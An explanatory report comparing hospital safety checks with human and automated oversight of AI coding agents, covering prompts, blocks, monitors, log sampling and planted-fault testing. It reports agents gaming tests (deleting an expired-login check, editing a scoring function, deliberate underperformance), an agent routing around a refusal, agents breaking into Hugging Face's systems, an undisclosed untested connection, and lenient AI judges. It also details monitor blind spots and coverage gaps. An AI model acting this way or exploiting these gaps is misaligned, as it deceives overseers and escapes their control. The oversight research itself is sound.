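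One group saw a window with the patient's name, gender and age, and had to click once to confirm them. Another had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before they could open the order screen, as Columbia University's *Our Impact* explains. A third group ordered as usual. The single click reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16% compared with ordering as usual, and typing reduced them by 40%.

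Software counted wrong-patient orders by looking for orders that a clinician cancelled within ten minutes and then placed for a different patient within the next ten. When the researchers checked 223 such cases, 170 were wrong-patient orders. Because the method detects only cancelled orders, it misses mistakes that clinicians didn't notice. If typing mainly prevented mistakes that they would have noticed anyway, the 40% overstates the benefit to patients.

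In *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department*, typing added 6.6 seconds to each session. A few seconds add up when errors are rare. NEJM Journal Watch describes a similar check in five New York emergency departments, where doctors had to wait at least 2.5 seconds before confirming the patient's identity. Wrong-patient orders fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000, so the departments averted one error for every 1,667 orders. Doctors spent 1.5 hours for each error averted, or about 3.2 seconds per order (5,400 seconds ÷ 1,667 orders).

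A developer who had to type for 6.6 seconds at each of 200 permission prompts a day would lose 22 minutes and would soon do it without thinking. If typing were required only for irreversible commands, of which ten coding sessions produce two on average, it would take 13 seconds over those ten sessions.

Typing a confirmation can become as automatic as clicking one. Lombardi (2016) describes an emergency department where the window for confirming a patient's identity covered about three-quarters of the screen. The wrong patient's details were still visible behind it, so a clinician could copy them without thinking about which patient they wanted.

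A prompt that displays "Delete customers-live? Type the database name to confirm" has the same weakness. The software should instead have the developer type the name of the database they want to delete before it shows the agent's choice, and go ahead only if the two match. If the developer types "customers-test", the software catches the error and doesn't delete customers-live. No trial has tested this version with agents.

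Hospitals have also reduced mix-ups without asking anyone to confirm anything. Newborns often have temporary names such as Babygirl Jackson and Babygirl Johnson. One intensive care unit added the mother's first name, giving Wendysgirl Jackson and Brendagirl Johnson, and the odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36%, according to Columbia University. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, a study of over 2.5 million orders, also found fewer wrong-patient orders when patients' photographs were displayed. Neither study assigned patients at random, but both changes are cheap and don't take up anyone's time. A company can likewise give its live and test databases clearly different names and put a red banner on anything live.

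### An alert that blocked the order

A block removes the decision. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial of a block at two Philadelphia hospitals (Strom et al., 2010). Warfarin, a blood thinner, can cause dangerous bleeding in patients who also take a common antibiotic, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. For about half of the nearly 2,000 clinicians, the software blocked any order that would combine the two drugs. To go ahead, they had to telephone the pharmacy or state that the antibiotic was to prevent one particular kind of pneumonia. The other half received the hospitals' usual telephone call from a pharmacist about the risk.

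In the trial, success meant that the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57% of the 194 alerts in the blocked group, compared with 13.5% of the 148 occasions in the other group when an alert would have appeared. The block worked best in the first three months and steadily less well after that, but the blocked group still had the higher success rate at the end.

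The block also delayed treatment that patients needed. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it as a preventive measure. Two others received warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days. The researchers found no infection or clot caused by the delays, but the ethics board ended the trial early. Before the trial, the board had been so sure the block would work that it questioned whether withholding the block from the other group was ethical.

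If the blocked group had responded like the other group, about 26 of its 194 alerts would have been successes instead of 111. The block therefore produced about 85 additional successes, along with four delays. The benefit may be smaller than it looks, because most of the 85 combinations might never have caused bleeding, and the trial did not measure how many would have. Four delays is also a lot for a group whose alerts concerned only 52 patients.

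*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* includes another alert that may have backfired. Surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced it to shorten preventive antibiotic courses in heart surgery.

Strom concluded that hospitals should use blocks very sparingly. His example of a suitable case, in HCPLive's *Do CPOE alerts do more harm than good*, was prescribing isotretinoin, which causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman. The antibiotic was a poor candidate for a block because some patients on warfarin urgently needed it, and the software couldn't identify them.

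### Reasons that stop meaning anything

Masud and colleagues found that doctors in Alabama often give a meaningless reason when they override allergy alerts. The most common was that the doctor would take precautions, with none named, so nobody could check whether the doctor had taken them.

The blocking alert in Philadelphia accepted only one reason on screen, and clinicians used it just seven times during the trial. That reason was specific, and a colleague could check it against the patient's record, so clinicians may have hesitated to enter it falsely. They may also have found it easier to telephone the pharmacy.

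A meaningless reason does more harm than an empty field. An investigator who reads "Needed for cleanup" beside a deleted database may believe that somebody considered the deletion before approving it. The field also takes time to fill in, which gives people another cause to resent the prompt.

A useful reason for an approval is one that software can verify. For example, the prompt could ask the developer which backup they would restore the database from, rather than why they want to delete it. The harness can then look up the backup and refuse the deletion if the backup doesn't exist or is a month old. In trying to answer honestly, the developer may also discover that there is no backup.

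If the software has to offer a list of reasons, it can shuffle them each time. When people read the list, they should choose each reason about as often wherever it appears. If they always choose whichever reason is at the top, their answers are meaningless and the organisation should remove the field.

### Approving what an AI has drafted

Doctors who answer patients' messages increasingly start from a reply drafted by AI. Sending the draft is a form of approval, and the doctor can read every word first. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports on an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), in which 20 primary-care doctors reviewed 18 drafts in a simulation. Four drafts contained serious errors. One misspelled a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, and one failed to treat signs of a possible blood clot as urgent. The fourth dismissed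 a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each of the four errors, and only one corrected them all. Yet 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

Between seven and nine doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited the draft but left the error in. An organisation that treats edits as proof of review would count those doctors as having checked the draft.

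The experiment was small, the patients were fictitious, and no group wrote replies without AI, so some doctors might have missed the blood clot even without it. In practice, doctors seem more reluctant to use the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real pilots used few of them and nearly always had to edit those they did use. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may spend longer correcting a draft than they would have spent writing the reply.

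The two most dangerous drafts read well but were wrong about urgency. A doctor who has just read a calm, sensible reply about stomach viruses is less likely to think of ketoacidosis. The software could show the patient's message first and ask the doctor to choose between "emergency", "see today" and "can wait" before it reveals the draft. A doctor who chose "emergency" would then notice that the draft didn't match that choice. Like asking for the database name first, this gets the person's judgement before the machine's answer can influence it. It would not help with a misspelled drug name, and nobody has tested it on these messages.

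### Choosing how much approval to ask for

The choice between a confirmation and a block depends on what a wrong action would cost and what it would cost to delay a right one. A block is the better choice if:

chance the action is wrong × share of wrong actions that people would confirm anyway × cost of the harm > chance the action is right × cost of the delay

Suppose 1% of an agent's requests to delete a database are wrong, people would confirm 60% of those wrong requests, and a block would delay each correct request by 30 minutes. A block is better than a confirmation if a wrong deletion sets work back by more than 4,950 minutes, or about 83 hours (0.99 × 30 ÷ (0.01 × 0.6)). A confirmation is therefore enough for a database that takes 20 hours to rebuild, but a block is better for one that nobody can rebuild. The calculation assumes that the block stops every wrong action, but the block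 in Philadelphia did not.

For most actions a rougher procedure is enough:

1. Find out how someone would undo the action and how long it would take. Count only methods that somebody has tried. If undoing it is quick and cheap, let the agent go ahead and review the result later.
2. If each step is easy to undo but the whole job could go in the wrong direction for hours, ask for approval of the plan. The plan should name anything the agent intends to delete or switch off.
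3. If the action is hard to undo but sometimes right, require an active confirmation, in which the person supplies the target or the backup themselves.
4. If the action is hard to undo, almost never right, and can wait, block it. Anyone who really needs it can do it without the agent.
5. If a delay could do as much damage as the action, don't block it. Send the confirmation to someone who is on call and has the authority to decide.

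For the company that runs a login service, this might produce the following choices:

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Cost of an hour's delay | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edit a file in the project folder | Yes, in seconds | Low | No approval; review before release |
| Move the login service to new software | Yes, but a day's work may be lost | Low | Plan approval |
| Delete a database with a tested backup | Mostly; recent entries are lost | Moderate | Active confirmation |
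| Switch to a standby server in an outage, losing a few minutes of data | No | Very high | Active confirmation by the engineer on call |
| Change the agent's own permissions | Not reliably | Low | Block |

Some products already divide actions similarly. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computing jobs with agents, lets the agent read anything and edit the user's project folders without asking. It always asks before the agent writes elsewhere in the user's home folder, because the agent could otherwise change its own permissions. It also asks before submitting a job, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. According to Anthropic, a company using Claude Code can write rules that block an action in every mode or force a prompt even in auto mode.

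The first row of the table would let the agent delete the expired-login check without asking anyone. That is acceptable only if somebody reads the edit before release. A permission prompt for each edit would be a poor substitute for that review, because the developer would probably approve the deletion along with the other edits.

Where a prompt is justified, it should show whether and how the person can undo the action, as Salerno and colleagues recommend. They also found that a refusal can be ambiguous. After one developer turned down several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on by another route, and the developer couldn't tell whether the new route went against the refusal. A prompt could offer two ways to refuse, one that rejects only this command and one that also rules out any other way of achieving the same thing.

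Every block needs a way around it that works at any hour, and somebody should test it before an emergency. The company should also count how often the block delays a correct action. The Philadelphia researchers checked for delayed treatment every month. Without those checks, the hospitals would have seen only that fewer doctors were combining the two drugs.

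## Using software to read the logs first

If an agent may edit files without asking, a person or a program has to read the edits before release. A monitor, which is software that reads agent logs and flags possible faults, can go through every action within minutes. This is the strongest objection to comparing agent logs with clinical notes, because most of the hospital evidence is about long records that go unread until a busy person has time for them.

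The objection is only partly right, because monitors miss faults and somebody still has to deal with what they flag.

### From the log to a person

The work of a monitoring pipeline falls into six steps. For the auth.ts run in which the agent deleted the expired-login check, they might go like this (the scores are invented):

1. Collect. The harness sends the monitor every tool call and its result, along with the developer's request.
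2. Group related actions. The failed test, the edit and the second test run go together, so that the monitor sees the deletion in context.
3. Score. The monitor estimates how likely the group is to contain a fault, and gives it 70 out of 100.
4. Flag. The pipeline flags every group that scores above 60.
5. Send to a person. The lead developer receives the flag with the deleted line, the monitor's reason and a deadline.
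6. Record the outcome. The developer notes whether the flag was right and what they did about it.

The sixth step is easy to skip, but without it nobody can tell whether 60 is a sensible threshold.

The classifier that replaces permission prompts in Claude Code reads an action before it happens. Most of the monitors described below read it afterwards, so they can take its results into account without making the agent wait, but they can't prevent an action that takes effect at once.

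### How software can explain hospital access logs

Hospitals have a similar problem reading the logs of who opened which patient's record. An EHR's audit log includes the viewer, the action, the time and the patient, according to *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care*. Hospitals let many more people open a record than need to, because overly tight restrictions could stop a doctor from treating a patient. They rely on the log to catch snooping afterwards.

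But the logs are far too long to read. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) reports that one system at the University of Michigan recorded over four million entries in a week. Hospitals commonly examined the log only after a complaint or to protect well-known patients.

Fabbri and LeFevre had software look for an innocent reason for each access instead of a suspicious one. An explanation is a chain of database entries that connects the patient to the person who opened the record. If Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave, the appointment explains why he opened her record. If Bob had an appointment with Dr Mike, and Dave works in Mike's department, together these explain why Dave opened Bob's record. An appointment between Alice and some other doctor does not alone explain why Dave opened her record, because it doesn't connect her to him.

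Each kind of chain covers many accesses. The software found the common kinds automatically, and an administrator could check them before they were used. Where the database didn't show which staff worked together, the software inferred it. It could explain over 94% of the more than 4.5 million accesses in the log.

That is a large reduction, but 6% of 4.5 million still leaves 270,000 unexplained accesses. Privacy staff would need up to 4,500 hours to examine them at one minute each, so they would still have to rank or sample them.

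An explained access may still be improper. In one of Fabbri and LeFevre's examples, an access counts as explained because the same person had opened the record before, so a snooper's first visit would excuse the second. The 94% measures how much of the log software can set aside and doesn't indicate how many snoopers it would catch. Later research hasn't settled this. *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns* notes that tests on real audit logs are rare and researchers have not thoroughly examined how to reduce false alarms or track changes in a model's performance.

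A company could explain an agent's actions in the same way, by connecting each one to the user's request. The developer's request to fix the failing tests in auth.ts explains why the agent opened the file, ran the tests and edited the code. But it also explains the edit that deleted the expired-login check. To catch that edit, a monitor has to judge what the edit did.

### Three tests of a monitor's judgement

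Sun and colleagues built a set of tests called AgentMonBench to measure this kind of judgement in software engineering. It has three parts, each with 100 cases:

- SpecGAP. The researchers deleted about five requirements from a project's written specification and left the code alone. The monitor has to find what the code does that the specification no longer mentions, such as how a program scores unanswered questions.
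- SilentSwap. They left the specification alone and changed five behaviours in the code, in ways that the project's existing tests did not detect. The monitor has to find the changes.
- FeedbackTrace. They took real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had decided. The monitor sees the session up to the objection, and has to identify the decision and cite the log entries that show it.

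SilentSwap most closely resembles the auth.ts run. If the specification requires the service to reject expired logins, the agent has changed a documented behaviour and every test still passes.

Sun and colleagues also tested organising the material into what they call an evidence graph before the monitor reads it. For an agent's session, software combines each user demand with the agent's actions and response to form a unit. It then groups the units by task, keeps them in order, and labels the latest task "current" and earlier ones "history". For code, a unit consists of a condition, an operation and a result. The software shows the monitor the parts that match the specification and any parts directly connected to them. Every item keeps a reference to its source. The software builds the graph with fixed rules and no language model, so it can't add an action that never happened, though the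 monitor could still report one after reading the graph.

In the table, the first number in each pair is the monitor's score with the original material and the second is its score with the graph. The SpecGAP score combines how many of the missing requirements the monitor found with how many of its findings were right. The SilentSwap score measures how well the lines the monitor cited overlapped with the changed lines. For both, a perfect score is 1. The FeedbackTrace figure is the share of sessions in which the monitor cited at least one of the right log entries.

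| Monitor | SpecGAP | SilentSwap | FeedbackTrace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.25, 0.33 | 0.40, 0.46 | 53%, 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.28, 0.39 | 0.42, 0.62 | 54%, 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.46, 0.51 | 0.46, 0.67 | 55%, 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.29, 0.43 | 48%, 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.38, 0.37 | 0.26, 0.49 | 54%, 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.12, 0.22 | 0.29, 0.41 | 34%, 37% |
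| Kimi K3 | 0.49, 0.56 | 0.56, 0.68 | 55%, 61% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.48, 0.53 | 0.56, 0.71 | 51%, 57% |

With the original logs, monitors missed the evidence for 45% to 66% of the decisions that users later objected to, compared with 39% to 63% with the graph. The graph helped more in SilentSwap, where it raised every model's score.

The FeedbackTrace figures may slightly understate how well monitors did, because a monitor that cited a different but equally good log entry was counted as having missed. But Sun and colleagues also scored whether the monitor had described the right decision, with half credit for a partial match, and no model averaged more than 0.52 out of 1.

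The best current monitors would probably do better, because six of the eight models ran with reasoning off, the other two ran with it set to low, and stronger models now exist. But FeedbackTrace includes only decisions that a user noticed. Monitors are most valuable for decisions nobody notices, which may be harder to find. Every session in the test also contained a decision worth flagging, so the hit rates don't measure how often a monitor would falsely flag an ordinary session.

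A monitor can read a log that no person would finish, but it is still more likely to miss something when the log is long. Sun and colleagues divided the sessions into thirds by length and averaged the results of three models. With the original logs, the hit rate fell from 67% for the shortest sessions to 42% for the longest, which typically ran to about 86,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Using the graph raised the hit rate for the longest sessions by 11 percentage points.

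The researchers also connected the graph to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for five research tasks based on real problems. In one task, the agent's checks of an outside service passed only because they used saved responses. The added review found this and told the user that nobody had tested the live connection. Without the review, Codex did not disclose the problem in any of the five tasks. These cases show how such a review could work, but five selected examples are not enough to estimate how often it would work.

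### A lenient judge

A language model also judged the 99 self-report claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked by hand. The model accepted 67% of them, while the human reader accepted 36%.

| | Model accepted | Model rejected | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human found support | 29 | 7 | 36 |
| Human found no support | 37 | 26 | 63 |
| Total | 66 | 33 | 99 |

The human reader agreed with 26 of the model's 33 rejections but found no support for 37 of the 66 claims the model accepted. If the company had used this model as a monitor, its flags would have been worth reading, but the lack of a flag would have been little evidence that a claim was supported.

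The judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger model's judgments might match people's more often. Most of the sessions came from Claude Code, so the judge may also have been assessing output from closely related models. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich mention that models can favour output from their own family, but they did not test whether this explains the leniency.

Investigators at METR noticed something similar with a much stronger model while studying a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, so METR used other agents to read them. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) quotes METR's warning that GPT-5.6 Sol would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reviewing.

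One possible remedy is to have the monitor judge the action log before reading the agent's explanation. The monitor should still read the explanation, which may contain useful evidence, but it could then compare it with its own assessment. Neither study tested this remedy.

Reading logs with software can be expensive. METR's investigation cost about $400,000 in model use, or roughly $300 per transcript. That overstates the cost of ordinary monitoring, because the investigators were trying to reconstruct an entire incident and also analysed a message board with 1.2 million file fragments.

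### Finding every fault or estimating how common faults are

Hall and Thompson tested several models as monitors on agent logs that METR's reviewers had labelled. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the best monitors caught nearly all the cases in which an agent had cheated on its task and about 80% of those in which it had deliberately underperformed. All the monitors caught a case in which an agent had edited the function that scored its work so that every answer would pass.

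The monitors had to raise more false alarms to catch more of the remaining cases. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are unsuitable where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is.

A monitor can be good at the second job while missing individual cases, because a user who knows its error rates can correct for them:

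share of runs with a fault = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a monitor flags 80% of faulty runs, wrongly flags 5% of sound runs, and flags 8% of all runs. The estimated share of runs with a fault is then (0.08 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or 4%. A team could use this estimate to see whether its agent had become less reliable since last month, though it doesn't identify which runs were faulty.

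The estimate is sensitive to the monitor's error rates. If the false-alarm rate were 6% instead of 5%, the estimate would fall to 2.7%. A company's reviewers therefore have to measure these rates by labeling a sample of its own logs, instead of taking them from a published test.

### What OpenAI monitors

OpenAI described how it monitors its own agents in a March 2026 account, summarised by SecurityBrief New Zealand. In standard internal coding work, the monitor read the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning, tool calls and results, and people saw only the interactions it flagged. Less than 0.1% of the traffic was outside the monitor's coverage, mainly in custom or local setups.

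*OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that over five months, the monitor read tens of millions of agent runs and sent about 1,000 moderate alerts for human review, many of them caused by deliberate tests. If the total was 20 million runs, that is one moderate alert for every 20,000. These figures don't establish whether the other runs were sound.

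After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concluded that the monitor it had since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that the monitor wasn't running on that work. OpenAI was judging its own product in hindsight, so its conclusion is weak evidence of how well the monitor would have performed. But the incident does show why a company should list the work its monitor doesn't cover, since even a small uncovered share could include the most dangerous tasks.

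By late October, OpenAI was monitoring every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (in which a model learns by practising tasks) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers, followed by a human response:

- probes that examine activity inside the model
- a model that reviews the agent's work
- an agent that investigates
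- a further automated investigation

OpenAI also audits current internal traffic and tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that outside testers found gaps in the system as it stood in July.

OpenAI also monitors its customers' agents. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's report on the model's safety testing, says that monitoring covers all external use of the model with tools and takes significant computing power. Customers still need to check how their own agents connect to the model. According to OpenAI's developer page *Misalignment monitoring*, the monitoring excludes requests made through the Chat Completions interface. For some requests through the newer Responses interface, the monitor can send an alert but doesn't stop the conversation automatically.

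### Answering a flag before it is too late

A flag means somebody needs to review the agent's actions. It doesn't establish that the agent acted against instructions, according to OpenAI's developer page. The monitor runs while the agent is acting, so an action may be complete by the time the flag arrives, and stopping the conversation doesn't undo it.

The time available depends on the action. A flag is useful for preventing harm only if:

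time to raise the flag + time until someone reads it + time to act < time until the effect is hard to reverse

Suppose a company releases new login code at 5 p.m. every day. The monitor takes ten minutes to flag a problem, and the lead developer reads flags at 11 a.m. and 3 p.m. If the agent deletes the expired-login check at 3:30, the monitor flags it at 3:40, but the code goes live before the developer sees the flag. The company could have the developer read flags again at 4:30, or have the software hold any release that has an unread flag. The second option is safer because it still works when the developer is ill.

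For a deletion that takes effect in seconds, no reading schedule is fast enough. Such actions need a confirmation or a block beforehand.

The company also needs enough people to read the flags. If an agent completes 1,000 runs a day without problems, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 5% will wrongly flag 50 of them. Reviewing those at ten minutes each takes more than eight hours. If the staff don't have that much time, the company should narrow what the monitor flags.

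When its monitor stops a conversation, OpenAI tells developers to send no further actions for it, keep the relevant records, and not retry the work automatically. The person responsible for the task should then compare what the agent did with what they wanted, and review any changes it made. An alert may not include a reason, and OpenAI warns that its alerts aren't a complete audit history, so a company using the agent needs its own action log to find out what happened.

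The person still has work to do after the agent stops. If the deletion of the check has gone live, somebody has to restore the check, find out who logged in with an expired login, and decide whether to tell the affected customers. A language model can draft each of these steps, but the company needs a named person to be responsible for them. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, sets out how the company tracks, investigates and discloses cases, and came with six reports on its models' behaviour. A small company could use something much simpler, such as a single list that records the owner, verdict, repair and date for each flag.

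### Sampling the runs that nobody flagged

People who read only flagged runs can measure false alarms but not misses. To estimate misses, they have to read a random sample of unflagged runs.

Suppose reviewers read 300 unflagged runs and find no fault. If 1% of all unflagged runs had a fault, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5%. The true rate is therefore probably below 1%. (This is the rule of thumb used earlier for samples without errors, 3/300.)

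The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they see. If they recognise only half, a clean sample of 300 puts the limit at 2% instead of 1%. If they recognise 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers blocked a dangerous command, the limit is about 7%.

| Faults found in 300 runs | Likely upper limit if reviewers recognise every fault | Likely upper limit if they recognise half |
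| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 4.2% |

Even a limit of 1% may be too high to be reassuring. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 runs a month, the monitor flags 100 of them, and 40 of those runs do contain faults. At a rate of 1%, the 9,900 unflagged runs would contain another 99. So reviewers could find no faults in a sample of 300 unflagged runs even if the monitor had caught only 40 of 139 faults, or 29%. To show that it probably caught at least 80%, they would have to read about 3,000 unflagged runs without finding a fault.

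Reading is slow, too. At 20 minutes for a typical coding session, 300 sessions take about 100 hours. A team could spread them over 12 weeks by reading 25 a week, which takes about eight hours each week. But the result applies to one agent, one monitor and one kind of work. If the company switches to a new model in week six, the first 150 sessions are weak evidence about the remaining 150.

The team can use its time better by drawing separate random samples from risky and routine work. The login company might read 200 unflagged runs that changed login code and 100 that didn't, and calculate a limit for each group. The team should also mix some flagged runs into the same queue without telling reviewers which are which. Otherwise reviewers may skim because they know the monitor didn't flag any of the runs.

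Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare faults, and reviewers may not know what to look for. Users' later actions can point to runs worth reading. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how reasoning models can use people's responses to find kinds of misbehaviour that developers had not anticipated. A company could similarly search for unflagged runs whose edits a developer reversed within a month. If someone has put the expired-login check back, a reviewer should read the run that removed it. The company should count runs found this way separately from the random sample, because they are more likely than most to contain a fault and including them would make the monitor look worse than it is.

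## Testing whether the oversight works

Reading a sample of unflagged runs reveals what a monitor missed only if the reviewers can recognise faults. An organisation can measure this by planting known faults in the work and counting how many the reviewers find and correct. Hospitals have tested their medication software this way since 2008, and researchers have now tried it on people who supervise coding agents.

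### Figures that look like oversight

Suppose the company that runs a login service reports these (invented) figures for the last quarter:

- The harness logged 99.9% of the agent's tool calls.
- Developers approved 4,000 permission prompts.
- They overrode 92% of the monitor's alerts.
- They kept each review open for six minutes on average.
- They rated their confidence in their reviews at 4.2 out of 5.

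A team that catches nearly every serious fault could produce these figures, and so could a team that catches almost none.

Several measures of oversight can mislead. A log can be complete even if nobody reads it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of its internal agents a week, and people review about 50 of them. The number of approvals includes those that people gave without reading, and Anthropic's paid testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands planted in their prompts. A high override rate may only mean that most of the alerts were false. Six minutes on screen may include time spent on a phone call rather than reading. People can also become more confident without becoming more accurate, as happened with the new display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested.

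To calculate a catch rate, the company has to know how many faults there were to find. Nobody knows that number in ordinary work, but the company can plant a known number of faults, such as 30, and count how many are caught.

### Thirty-six programmers and 71 silent defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people with at least basic Python skills use a coding agent to write six short functions each. Everyone received two tasks of each kind:

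- Correct code, which passed the automatic checks.
- A silent defect, in which the code was wrong but still passed the checks.
- A visible failure, in which the code failed the checks and a comment pointed to the problem.

Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They had to pass the checks before handing in a task, but the researchers had told them the checks covered only basic functions.

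One task was to add up customers' charges and refunds. The silent defect made the program ignore refunds. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a nonzero balance, but rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed the defect.

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three senses of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully a person thinks they evaluated the agent's work, which the study measured with ratings of confidence and thoroughness. Behavioural oversight is what the person visibly does to seek or evaluate evidence, such as inspecting the code or running an extra test. Effective oversight means the person found the planted defect and fixed it.

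Participants met the behavioural measure of oversight, doing at least one check beyond the compulsory one, in 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results. But they fixed the defect in only 28 of the 71 (39%).

| Stage | Tasks that reached it | Share of the previous stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The code had a silent defect | 71 | |
| The participant checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 56% |
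| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 88% |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
| The participant fixed it | 26 | 87% |

(Participants fixed the other two defects without following this path.)

Most of the loss came from how participants chose what to check. In 23 tasks, they did only generic checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code. In another five, they had evidence of the defect in front of them but didn't realise what it meant.

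Participants' confidence ratings barely distinguished the tasks where they fixed the defect from those where they missed it. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it (79%). Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they didn't. But these ratings were mainly useful for comparing one person's tasks with each other. People who generally rated themselves as very thorough did not check more than others, so a manager can't use the ratings to compare two reviewers.

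Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on those where they failed. This is weak evidence for setting a minimum review time, because fixing a defect takes time, so some of the difference could be a result of finding it. Tasks with longer average times also didn't always have higher catch rates. The billing task had the highest catch rate (75%) and the shortest average time (6.1 minutes). People spent an average of 8.7 minutes on a task about overlapping class times, and only one of 12 found the defect.

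Tracking keyboard activity would be even worse. Participants spent 62% of the time not typing when they succeeded, probably because they were reading or thinking, compared with 43% when they failed. Eye tracking and heart measurements did not reliably indicate success either.

Programming skill seemed to matter. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

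When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 (50%). When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed one of 11 (9%). Noticing a failure may therefore make people more careful, but only until the agent gets a task right. The 11 tasks came from just six people, and even if the tasks were independent, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 40%. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

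The overall detection rate of 39% is also specific to these six defects, whose individual rates ranged from 8% to 75%. The exercises were short, and one participant said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. Developers who have to repair their own product might check more carefully, but they also have far more code to read.

### How hospitals test their medication software

The Leapfrog Group, which rates American hospitals on safety, includes a test of medication-ordering software in its annual survey. Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026) describe the test in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*. The hospital enters 10 to 14 fictitious patients into its live EHR. A prescriber then orders drugs for them and records any warning that appears. The score is the share of unsafe orders that triggered a correct warning.

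Nearly all the unsafe orders come from real cases in which patients were injured or died, according to *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020). One example in the Leapfrog Group's *Guidance for the 2025 Leapfrog CPOE Evaluation Tool* (2025) is a tenfold overdose of digoxin, a heart drug.

The designers made the test hard to game. Each hospital gets a slightly different version and has six hours to finish. Some orders should not produce any warning, and a hospital that reports too many warnings on them gets no score and can't retake the test for 120 days. A separate category counts unnecessary warnings about low-priority drug combinations. Hospitals learn their score in each category, but they learn which orders they missed only when those orders were potentially fatal.

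In early tests at 214 hospitals, computerized prescribing systems missed on average half of the unsafe orders and a third of the potentially fatal ones, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Report Suggests Potential Dangers From Using Computerized Prescribing Systems*. Classen and colleagues report that the average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018. More recent scores are around 75%, according to Co and colleagues. Nearly 3,000 hospitals took the test in 2024.

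Leapfrog Group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* reports that the share of hospitals meeting Leapfrog's standard rose from 66% in 2018 to 90% in 2025. But a hospital can pass if its software warns about only 60% of the serious errors in the test, according to Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026).

Co and colleagues also ran the test on Medi-Span, a commercial drug database that many hospitals use to generate alerts. With every alert switched on, it scored 94%. The 358 hospitals in their sample that used it averaged between 61% and 69% from 2017 to 2019. For drugs unsuitable for older patients, Medi-Span scored 100% and the hospitals averaged 22% in 2018. The brand of EHR explained only about 0.1% of the differences between hospitals. In 2024, the 16 hospitals of one health system, all using the same EHR and drug database, scored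 from 26% to 89%.

Switching on every alert would also overwhelm doctors with false ones, so it would not be a good response. The results are still a good reason for a company not to rely on a vendor's test of its monitor, because the company's own settings may matter more than the product.

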